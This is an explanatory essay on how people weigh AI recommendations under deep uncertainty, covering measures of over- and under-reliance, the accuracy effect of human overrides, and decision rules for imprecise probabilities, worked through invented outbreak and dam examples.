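# Human judgment and AI advice under deep uncertainty

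## The question, its terms and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an action or makes a prediction, and a person makes the final decision. Judges who set bail work this way in parts of the United States, and so do many doctors, lenders and recruiters. Researchers have mostly studied tasks where somebody eventually learns the right answer, such as whether a scan showed a tumour. People also take machine advice on decisions where nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, and it is much less clear what the person contributes to those decisions.

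An invented case shows the difficulty. A regional health official is in the third week of an outbreak of a new respiratory virus. A forecasting system recommends closing the schools for six weeks, and the official must accept or refuse by Friday. The system gives an 80% chance that closure will keep the hospitals below capacity. But its developers fitted it to influenza and older coronaviruses, and nobody yet knows how readily children pass on the new virus, so the 80% describes how the system did on other diseases.

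She might sign because the screen shows a high number and she would have to explain a refusal. She would then be approving the decision without governing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers two tests for whether a person governs a decision, and a signature alone passes neither. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour has to respond to the human's reasons, so it would have been different if the official had learned that children rarely infect adults, or had cared more about lost schooling. Under "tracing", the behaviour has to lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it, so that somebody can fairly answer for the result.

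### Risk, uncertainty and judgment

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar events. For example, a champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so the loss can be treated as a regular cost of the business. He used "uncertainty" for cases so unlike any others that they belong to no class with a known frequency. The official's outbreak is uncertain in this sense because it is the only one of its kind.

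Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out the wider idea of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Under deep uncertainty, the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how actions lead to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. The official faces all three problems. She does not know the transmission rate, or whether closing schools keeps children apart or sends them to their grandparents. The people she answers to also disagree about how many weeks of teaching it is worth giving up to free a hospital bed.

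Her evidence may still narrow the chance of success to a range, such as 40% to 85%. Such probabilities are called incomplete or imprecise, and decision theorists have several competing rules for making choices with them.

AI regulation is a real example. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More computing power does not remove the dilemma, because the data do not exist yet.

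Judgment here means a person's weighing of a case without a formal method. It includes both predictive judgment, which is estimating what will happen, such as whether the hospitals will fill, and evaluative judgment, which is deciding what matters and how much risk to bear. Even if a machine could forecast far better than people, someone would still have to decide how much lost schooling is tolerable.

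A recommendation usually combines a forecast with a value judgment. "Close the schools" combines a forecast with the choice somebody made, when building the system, to count hospital beds and perhaps not reading ages. An official who accepts the forecast can accept that choice without noticing it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people pick among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can scrutinize its reasoning less. If the reasoning contains the value judgments, they may miss them.

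### Three claims about the human veto

People who defend human oversight tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: that a person can veto the AI, that those vetoes improve the results, and that the person has the right to decide.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the "human-in-the-loop" solely as a decision-maker who can choose to override a recommendation the system has already generated. A person can have this power formally but not in practice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it means little unless overseers know they may override, have trained on cases where the system was wrong, see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing the queue.

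Vetoes often do not improve results. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on lie detection, people guided by a model with an accuracy of 0.90 reached only 0.76. They would have scored about 0.89 if they had accepted all of its judgments. The evidence from courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that overrides are frequent and that a subset of judges outperform the algorithm. The judges who do not outperform it have the same veto.

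The standard for "improve" also varies. Schoeffer and colleagues ask only whether the final decisions are better than those the machine would have made alone. Synergy is a stricter standard, which requires the human and machine together to outperform either one alone.

The right to decide has yet another basis. A patient has the right to refuse an operation that would very probably help, even if refusing turns out badly. Public officials hold a version of this right because they answer for the outcome and can be removed from office, and some legal systems turn it into a duty of oversight. Experiments on accuracy cannot refute a right of this kind, and holding the right is not evidence that the decisions are good. People are more tempted to treat it as evidence under deep uncertainty, because there is so little evidence on results.

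### The vocabulary of error

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice. Trust is an attitude, and either can easily exist without the other. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts a risk-scoring program after a bad experience but still bases sentences on it, because there is no alternative or to shift the responsibility. Researchers therefore learn little about what people will do with a system by asking how much they trust it.

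Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence and to stop checking it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) connects it with two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without verifying it, as when the official closes the schools although the reports on her desk show that children are not spreading the virus. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the virus spreads through care homes but nobody looks because the dashboard shows no alert. Researchers disagree about whether automation complacency, the slackening of attention around a reliable system, is distinct from automation bias or the same thing.

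An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, measured as the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. Errors of omission fit this scheme only if the system's silence counts as a recommendation that nothing is wrong. It does in a yes-or-no screening task, but often does not elsewhere. For example, if a system monitors hospitals and has no data on care homes, its silence about care homes is not a recommendation.

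### Why agreement is not over-reliance

How often an official accepts a machine's advice does not by itself show whether she relies on it too much. If she accepts it 95 times in 100, she may be approving it without scrutiny, or the machine may be right 95 times in 100 and she may be rejecting only its mistakes. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) makes the general point that no acceptance rate is correct in itself, which is why researchers define over- and under-reliance by whether the advice was right.

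There is a further complication. Suppose that the official had already decided to close the schools before she opened the dashboard. She agrees with the machine and has not relied on it at all. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. Their reliance level is

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

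the probability that the final action $a$ follows the machine's recommendation $y^{AI}$, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own answer $y^{H}$. Where the two coincide, reliance has no defined value.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of counting over-reliance. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, on which any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance. Another ten followed Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The remaining two assessed whether the machine's influence did good or harm. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer, sees the machine give the same wrong answer, and sticks with it. This is over-reliance on the traditional view, but for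 Schemmer and colleagues it is no evidence about reliance either way. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour, so a reader comparing percentages across papers has to check the denominators. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, uses the ordinary words "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" but counts only initial disagreements.

The common measures differ in what they require:

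| Measure | What it counts | Needs the person's first answer? | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all cases in which the final decision matches the advice | No | No |
| Switch rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the advice | Yes | No |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Yes | No |
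| Over-reliance | Share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts | No | Yes |
| Under-reliance | Share of right recommendations that the person rejects | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share of cases in which the person switches | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share of cases in which the person holds firm | Yes | Yes |

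Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In a laboratory, it is easy to get people's own answers before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did so. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decision-makers see the case and the recommendation together, and that asking them to answer first could change the result by anchoring them to their own guess.

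Accepting wrong advice can be sensible, which is another reason not to equate acceptance with failure. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was the better choice given what was known at the time. If a test is right 99 times in 100 and a doctor has no reason to doubt a particular result, following it is a sound strategy even if that result turns out to be wrong. Outcome grading is also possible only afterwards, so it cannot guide someone who still has to choose.

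### What an override does to accuracy

The effect of a veto on results follows from simple bookkeeping. Every case falls into one of four bins: the person accepts right advice, accepts wrong advice, overrides right advice, or overrides wrong advice. The machine alone would have been correct in every case where its advice was right, whether or not the person accepted it. In a yes-or-no task the final decisions are correct where the person accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues write out both totals. Subtracting one from the other cancels the accepted cases and leaves the correct overrides minus the wrong ones. In general form:

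**change in accuracy = override rate × (human accuracy − machine accuracy on the overridden cases)**

The last four words carry the weight. How good the person or the machine is on average does not enter into it.

Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and a person overrides it in 100 cases, 40 of which it had wrong. The person corrects 40 decisions and spoils 60, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 880 and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. The formula gives the same result: 10% × (40% − 60%) = −2 percentage points. The person accepted 60 of the machine's 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance of 60%, and rejected 60 of its 900 right ones, an under-reliance of 6.7%.

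If the machine is instead wrong in 60 of the 100 overridden cases, the person corrects 60 errors and introduces 40, and accuracy rises to 92%. Over-reliance is 40% and under-reliance is 4.4%.

The person in the losing case has real skill. Overriding at random would have caught about 10 errors in 100 attempts and lowered accuracy to 82%. This person caught 40 and still lowered accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, overriding raises accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. That is hard to achieve against a machine that is wrong one time in ten, and it gets harder as machines improve. Schoeffer and colleagues show that with a machine of 90% accuracy, anyone who overrides more than 20% of cases must lower accuracy, however well they choose, because only 10% of cases have errors to fix. With a machine of 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%. By the same reasoning, the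 lie-detection result means that wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by 13 or 14 in every 100 judgments.

With more than two options, the standard is even stricter, because a person can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.

The example also shows why the term "over-reliance" can be confusing. Schoeffer and colleagues define it as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the share that is right. The person above accepted 90% of the advice of a machine that is right 90% of the time, so by this definition they neither over-relied nor under-relied. Yet they accepted 60% of the wrong advice, because they overrode the right number of recommendations but chose poorly which ones to override.

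Guo and colleagues measure this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The split is useful because the usual measure can lead researchers to give bad advice. Suppose a person overrides the machine in 40 of the 1,000 cases, and it was wrong in 15 of those 40. Accuracy drops from 90% to 89%. Of the 110 errors that remain, 85 are wrong recommendations that the person accepted, so a researcher counting errors would diagnose over-reliance and urge more scepticism. But this person would have done better by accepting every recommendation, and more scepticism would help only if they also got better at spotting the machine's mistakes.

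### When nobody has the answer key

Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance, or applying the override formula, requires eventually knowing which recommendations were right. Under deep uncertainty, this knowledge is often unavailable, in different ways depending on what is missing.

If only the probabilities are missing, we may still observe an outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence about whether the decision was sound. If the model of cause and effect is missing, the outcome may not help at all. Suppose the official closes the schools and the hospitals cope. They might also have coped with the schools open, but nobody can observe what would have happened. If people disagree about the value of the outcomes, no later fact can show who was right. Researchers who study chatbots have met a mild form of this problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025)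 uses the terms "desirable" and "undesirable" advice in place of correct and incorrect, which is reasonable, but someone must still decide what is desirable.

Grading the strategy instead of the outcome has the same problem. We can't say that following the AI was the better choice without some idea of how often the AI and the person are each right in similar cases. The ideal decision-maker described by Guo and colleagues also relies on a known distribution linking cases, recommendations and true answers, which isn't available for a new virus.

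Reliance can still be measured without knowing the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions that tested whether different algorithmic scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This can be measured even when nobody can say who deserved a place. A ministry could run a similar test by giving matched groups of its officials the same outbreak file with different recommendations attached. The result would show how much the recommendations influence the officials' decisions, but not whether they should.

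The formula is still of some use when nobody can fill in its numbers, because it shows that anyone who defends the veto on grounds of accuracy must believe people are right more often than the machine in the cases they override. It is not enough to show that the machine is unreliable in unprecedented cases, because those cases are unprecedented for the official too. If both are guessing, her override does not improve accuracy, and her claim to decide would have to rest on evaluative judgment or on her right to make the choice.

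Theory can establish which rules of choice are coherent when probabilities are incomplete. Experiments can measure how people treat right and wrong advice when the experimenter knows the correct answers. Field studies can show the effects of overrides in working institutions, provided the outcomes are eventually recorded. Case reports can describe decisions made under deep uncertainty itself, but only one at a time and without a comparison.

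## How decision theory treats incomplete probabilities

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected utility. To apply it, a person needs a list of the possible states of the world, one probability for each state, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome would be. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s),$$

the average of its utilities across the states $s$, weighted by how probable each state is. The person takes the action with the highest average.

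Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and its council can reinforce the dam now for 30 million. If the council waits, it pays nothing unless a flood too high for the old dam comes this winter, which would do 100 million of damage. Suppose also that the reinforced dam would certainly hold, and that a cost twice as large is twice as bad for the town. If the flood has probability $p$, waiting has an expected cost of $100p$ million, while reinforcing costs 30 million whether or not the flood comes. Reinforcing therefore has the lower expected cost if $p$ is above 0.3, and waiting does if $p$ is below 0.3.

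The council has a short river record and two flood models, which put $p$ at 0.1 and 0.6. Its engineers see no grounds for excluding any value in between. The expected cost of waiting could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 60 million, and the threshold lies inside that range.

### Arguments for settling on one number

Many theorists would tell the council to pick a probability anyway. Their best-known theorem comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, point out that Savage's first axiom requires the person to be able to compare any two acts. A council that cannot rank reinforcing against waiting breaks that axiom, and the theorem gives it no independent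 reason to satisfy it.

A second argument, the Dutch book argument, treats a person's degrees of belief as the odds at which they would bet, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Beyond Uncertainty*. If those odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell the person a package of bets that loses money however things turn out.

This version of the argument assumes that the person has one price for each bet, at which they would either buy or sell. The council could instead pay up to 10 for a ticket worth 100 if there is a flood, refuse to sell the same ticket for less than 60, and do nothing at the prices in between. No bookmaker can be certain of profiting from someone who trades like that. The argument therefore rules out incoherent odds, but not a gap between buying and selling prices.

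### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. When the prizes are equal, many people bet on drawing red rather than blue, and many of them also bet on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow".

If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the three probabilities, the first choice requires $r > b$. The second requires $b + y > r + y$, which simplifies to $b > r$, so no numbers satisfy both.

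A range of probabilities can explain both choices. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while blue's could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning compares 1/3 with 0 and bets on red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow," the first could be as low as 1/3 and the second is exactly 2/3, so the same person chooses "blue or yellow," again avoiding the bet with unknown odds.

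The significance of the urn experiment is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust across many experiments but cites some in which it was rarer than theorists usually assume. It also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's alternative explanation, that people may carry a sensible suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet often knows something they don't, into a laboratory where it doesn't apply. On that account, they have ordinary probabilities but misunderstand the bet. Even evidence that people hold imprecise beliefs would not show that it is rational to hold them.

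### Belief as a set of probabilities

The argument for using a set of probabilities instead of a single one is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, possibly bent, has never been tossed. A person who assigns one probability to each event will probably give heads 0.5 for both coins, even though there is far more evidence about the first. John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence its weight, as opposed to its balance, which is how far it favors one outcome over another. With sets, the first coin gets 0.5 and the second gets a range, perhaps from 0 to 1.

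Defenders of single probabilities can fairly reply that the two beliefs differ in how much new evidence changes them. One more toss barely changes the belief about the tested coin but changes the belief about the other coin a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but notes that it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin today, which many people want to do.

Formally, the person's belief is a set $P$ of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a complete, precise opinion consistent with the evidence. When new evidence arrives, each member updates in the usual way, and the updated opinions form the new set. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give an event define a range, but the range alone leaves out information in the set. In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every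 member agrees that they add up to 2/3.

The dam is like a set of 100 marbles in which 10 mean a flood, 40 mean no flood, and 50 could mean either. The probability of a flood is therefore between 0.1 and 0.6. Precise probabilities can also produce a range. If a disaster needs both a storm and a jammed sluice gate, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on whether storms tend to jam the gate. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.3, which is right only if the events are unrelated.

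Sets of probability distributions also arise when theorists drop the axiom that every pair of acts is comparable. Nau (2006) explains in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that, if utilities are fixed, such a set can represent a person's preferences. The person prefers one act to another only when every distribution in the set favours it.

Having no preference in this sense differs from being indifferent. If the council were indifferent between reinforcing and waiting, a discount of 1 million from the builder would make it prefer reinforcing. With a range of 0.1 to 0.6, the council still has no preference after the discount, because some members of the committee favour waiting at 29 million, and some would do so at any price above 10 million.

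### Six rules and one dam

Once probabilities form a set, each option has a range of expected costs, and theorists disagree about how to compare ranges. The main rules give the council different instructions:

| Rule | Calculation for the dam (millions) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Highest expected cost: 30 for acting, 60 for waiting | Act |
| Maximax (most optimistic) | Lowest expected cost: 30 for acting, 10 for waiting | Wait |
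| Hurwicz, with weight $\alpha$ on the worst case | 30 for acting, $60\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$ for waiting | Act if $\alpha$ is above 0.4 |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret: 20 for acting, 30 for waiting | Act |
| E-admissibility | Acting is best if $p \geq 0.3$, waiting if $p \leq 0.3$ | Either |
| Bewley's rule | Neither option is better at every $p$ | Keep the status quo |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized maxmin expected utility in 1989. They kept the requirement that people can compare any two acts, weakened another standard axiom, and added an aversion to unknown odds. Their rule is less pessimistic than Abraham Wald's older maximin rule, which ranks acts only by their worst outcome and so would have the council pay anything up to 100 million to avoid a loss of 100 million. Maxmin expected utility ranks acts by their worst expected cost. If reinforcement cost 70 million,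 Wald's rule would still have the council act, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's would have it wait, because the expected loss is 60 million even under the most pessimistic probability.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With a weight of 0.4 on the worst case, waiting scores 24 + 6 = 30, which equals the price of the wall.

To apply the regret rule, the council works out how much more each option would cost, on average, than the better option at each probability in the range. It then chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret. Acting does worst at 0.1, where it costs 30 and waiting costs 10. Waiting does worst at 0.6, where it costs 60 and acting costs 30. The maximum regrets are 20 for acting and 30 for waiting, so the council acts. When one option has a certain cost and the other an uncertain one, as here, the rule gives the same answer as weighting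 the two ends of the range equally. It can therefore give a different answer from maxmin. If the range ran from 0.1 to 0.45, the maximum regrets would be 20 for acting and 15 for waiting, so the council would wait, whereas under maxmin it would still act.

Isaac Levi's E-admissibility allows any option that maximises expected utility for at least one probability in the set. Levi added a second step in which the person's values, such as a concern for security, can narrow the allowed options. A security-minded council might use maxmin at that stage and reinforce after all.

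Truman Bewley's rule adds inertia to unanimity, so a person leaves the status quo only for something better under every probability. If nobody has done anything about the dam yet, the council waits. But if the council signed a contract last year and the builders are already on site, reinforcing is the status quo, and under the same rule the work continues. Two towns with identical rivers, costs and evidence could do opposite things because one had signed a contract.

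With more than two options, maxmin can select one that E-admissibility excludes. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six gambles on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Maxmin selects a gamble that pays 2.35 for certain. E-admissibility excludes it because no probability in that range makes it the best of the six. A person who thinks that some precise probability is correct but unknown may find the maxmin choice hard to accept, since they know that another gamble is better at that probability, whatever it is. Someone who wants a guaranteed average will reply that knowing a better gamble exists doesn't help a person who can't tell which one it is.

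### What a report of "0.25" hides

Suppose the council buys a forecasting system that reports a flood probability of 0.25. The expected cost of waiting is then 25 million, which is less than 30 million, so the system recommends waiting. The screen does not show that the evidence allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.6, or that the recommendation would reverse above 0.3.

The developers may have reached 0.25 by giving the first flood model 70% of the weight and the second 30%, since 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. Weights of 60% and 40% would have given exactly 0.3, and with any less weight on the first model, the system would have recommended reinforcement. If a rival developer's system used the middle of the range, it would report 0.35 and recommend reinforcement, the opposite advice from the same evidence.

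The developers may well have good reason for the weights, such as knowing that the first model has done better on similar rivers. But if they chose 70% only because they had to enter some number, the council is acting on their guess and can't tell, because a well-supported 0.25 would look the same on the screen.

Reporting the range would fix this, but the system would then need one of the six rules to recommend anything, and its developers would have to decide how cautious the town should be.

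The 100 million loss figure involves a similar choice. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a graduate who cannot put precise numbers on her chances of succeeding in medical school or on how much she would like being a doctor. Councillors may likewise disagree about what a flooded cemetery is worth. The threshold is the cost of the wall divided by the loss, so a loss of 50 million puts it at 0.6 and a loss of 300 million puts it at 0.1. Disagreement about values alone can therefore spread the threshold across the whole range, and even a well-supported probability of 0.25 would leave the council divided.

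### Elga's pair of bets

The most discussed objection to imprecise probabilities is that they permit a kind of foolishness that precise ones rule out. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone whose probability for rain is the range from 10% to 80%. She knows she will get two offers in quick succession, and she will learn nothing about the weather between them.

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
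- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Together, the bets pay $5 whether or not it rains. Bet A alone is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B alone if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability accepts at least one. The imprecise believer's probabilities include some below 40% and some above 60%. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility, applied to each bet as it is offered, allows her to refuse both and so turn down a certain $5.

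Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all. The bettor could treat her range as if it were its midpoint, 45%. But then she would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is odd if her evidence is too thin to fix a probability. She could narrow her beliefs after refusing A, so that rain now looks at least 60% likely, but she has learned nothing about rain. Or she could plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan, because B's payoffs are the same as if nobody had offered her A.

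The argument has since weakened. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that it fails against maxmin expected utility if the person looks ahead. Such a person can see that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because A and B together guarantee $5 while A alone exposes her to a loss. She can also see that if she refuses A, she will refuse B, because B alone could have a negative expected value. Her first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she accepts A.

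Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend the permissive rules, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. On their view, a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both bets. Refusing both looks like a mistake if one judges the whole sequence of choices, but if one judges each choice separately, each refusal was reasonable and the loss of $5 is a consequence of having thin evidence.

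Even the maxmin defence requires someone who knows that both offers are coming and can predict her own response. A council in which one committee handles A and another handles B may have no such person. But the council would also have trouble if each committee used its own precise probabilities.

### Dilation, or paying not to know

Dilation occurs when learning something makes a belief less precise. The philosopher Roger White revived the problem in 2010 with a puzzle about a painted coin, and the dam example can illustrate the same problem.

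Suppose for the moment that the flood has a known probability of 0.2. Waiting has an expected cost of 20 million, so the council waits. Now an engineer finds an old gauge on the wall with a covered light. The gauge predicts floods perfectly and shows either red or green, but the builders left no record of which colour means a flood. Nobody has any idea how likely either code is. If $q$ is the probability that red means a flood, then after seeing red the probability of a flood is

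$$\frac{0.2q}{0.2q+0.8(1-q)}.$$

This is 0 when $q$ is 0 and 1 when $q$ is 1. Since the council can't exclude any value of $q$, its probability of a flood widens from exactly 0.2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Seeing green would widen it just as much.

Under maxmin expected utility, the council will reinforce for 30 million after seeing either colour, because the worst expected cost of waiting is then 100 million. The council can foresee this before uncovering the light. If the light stays covered, it will wait, at an expected cost of 20 million, so it should be willing to pay up to 10 million to keep the cover on. Elga's correction mentions the general result that maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. With precise probabilities and ordinary expected utility, free information never has a negative expected value.

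Defenders of sets reply that the light may be relevant to the flood. It is uninformative only if $q$ is exactly one half, and the council has no basis for that figure. If the members of a real committee each held a precise but different view of the code, they would disagree sharply about the flood after seeing red, and none of them would have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the belief after red and the belief after green are different sets, even though both give the flood a range from 0 to 1. A member who thinks a flood nearly certain after red would think it nearly impossible after green.

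This explains why the belief spreads, but it doesn't make paying to stay ignorant look sensible. The council could avoid the payment by deciding in advance to wait whatever the light shows, since that policy has an expected cost of 20 million for every value of $q$. It would then have to stick to that decision while looking at a red light that might mean certain disaster. As with Elga's bets, the problem comes from choosing one step at a time.

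### Caution and stakes

Critics also say that maxmin is too cautious. Suppose the council's range ran from 0.01 to 0.31. Waiting would be cheaper across almost the whole range, and often far cheaper. But its highest expected cost would be 31 million, more than the cost of building, so under maxmin the council would build. New evidence that changed only the lower end of the range would not affect this choice.

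The usual reply is that the set should contain only probabilities worth taking seriously, so the council should leave out 0.31 if it is far-fetched. That seems right, but the set then depends both on what the evidence strictly excludes and on somebody's decision about which remaining possibilities to ignore. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin made this decision explicit in 1982. In their theory, which Elga summarises, each probability distribution has a reliability rating, and the person applies maxmin only to those that are reliable enough.

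Brian Hill, in *Confidence and Decision* (2013), and Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), propose that how reliable a probability range needs to be should depend on the stakes. A person has a series of nested ranges and is more confident in the wider ones. For example, the engineers might tentatively say 0.2 to 0.28, but firmly believe only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.6. The tentative range is enough for a small decision, but for a large one the person should use the wide range, because they should rely only on what they firmly believe.

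A garden wall shows how this works with maxmin. The wall costs 30 to strengthen and 100 to replace, and the evidence about the flood is the same. With the tentative range, the worst expected cost of waiting is 28, less than the 30 it costs to strengthen the wall, so the owner waits. For the dam, the wide range gives 60 million, so the council acts. Expected utility has to rank the options the same way in both cases, because multiplying every utility by a million doesn't change the ranking.

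The proposal matches how careful people behave, since few would demand the same proof before repairing a fence as before evacuating a town. But it leaves unclear what counts as one decision. A ministry that protects a hundred thousand gardens could treat each as a small matter and wait every time, even though it would have acted if it had faced the same choice as a single national programme. The theory also does not specify how much confidence a given loss requires, which Hill treats as part of the decision-maker's own attitude to caution.

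### What the theory leaves open

All six rules agree when the range lies on one side of the threshold. If the council's range were 0.1 to 0.25, it should wait under every rule, and if the range were 0.4 to 0.6, it should reinforce. Bewley's rule gives the same answer whatever the status quo, because one option is then better at every probability. The theory leaves the decision open only when the range straddles the threshold, and somebody then has to choose the set, the rule and the degree of caution.

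Of these, the set is the one that evidence constrains most, though evidence cannot fix it completely. A council that excludes nothing, and so starts with a range from 0 to 1, can never narrow that range. Suppose it is unsure whether the second flood model is right, and each new measurement is ten times more likely if the model is right than if it is wrong. The measurements cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, and the other probabilities in the set still fill the gap between them however many measurements come in. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 instead, three such measurements raise its lower end to 0.91. The difference comes from trimming a hundredth from each end of the starting range, which no measurement requires the council to do.

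The decision rule is harder to justify with evidence, because the disputes about it concern what rationality requires. Troffaes asks which properties a person wants from a rule rather than naming a best one. E-admissibility keeps several options open and drops some as evidence accumulates. Maxmin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, which helps anyone facing a deadline but can make a decision look better supported than it is.

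The weight $\alpha$ in Hurwicz's rule sets how cautious a decision is, as does the confidence that Hill and Bradley require at each level of stakes. A council with a weight of 0.3 waits and one with 0.5 builds, even though both have read the flood evidence correctly. No evidence about floods could show which weight is right. These choices are partly evaluative in the sense used earlier, and the theory doesn't specify whether an official should make them case by case or a designer should make them in advance.

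### Possibilities missing from the list

Everything so far assumes that the council has listed the relevant states. Savage doubted that people can usually do this. *Making decisions in large worlds*, a paper on the limits of his theory, notes that he restricted it to "small worlds" and explained the restriction with two proverbs. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world they can cross some bridges only when they come to them.

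Steele and Stefánsson call the problem limited awareness. They imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants and become a pest. Her probabilities can be coherent even though her decision leaves out the most important possibility. The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth worked as hoped, though some other imported species did not.

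Bradley and Drechsler argue that adding states to a decision table can convert other kinds of uncertainty into uncertainty about the state of the world, but only by making that uncertainty much more severe. This method also can't account for states that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the council then thinks of a new possibility, that a landslide could burst the dam. Under reverse Bayesianism, it would assign the landslide a probability and scale down the old probabilities, keeping their ratio the same. If flood and no flood had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the landslide gets 0.1, they become 0.36 and 0.54. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because the ratio should sometimes change. The council may have learned of the danger because loggers had cleared the hillside, and bare hillsides also shed rain faster, which makes an ordinary flood more likely relative to no flood.

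Deciding what to do beforehand is harder, because the council may suspect that something is missing but be unable to say what. Steele and Stefánsson suggest adding a column for "something else". Their main example is solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. A policy-maker might prefer to try it under every contingency she can describe, but still decline because of others she can't describe.

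The same thing can happen at the dam. Suppose the flood has a probability of 0.4 among the listed possibilities, so that waiting costs 40 million on average and acting costs 30 million. Suppose also that "something else" has a probability of 0.05, and that in that case the building work does 300 million of harm while waiting does none. Acting then costs 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 300 = 43.5 million on average, and waiting costs 0.95 × 40 = 38 million, so the council should now wait.

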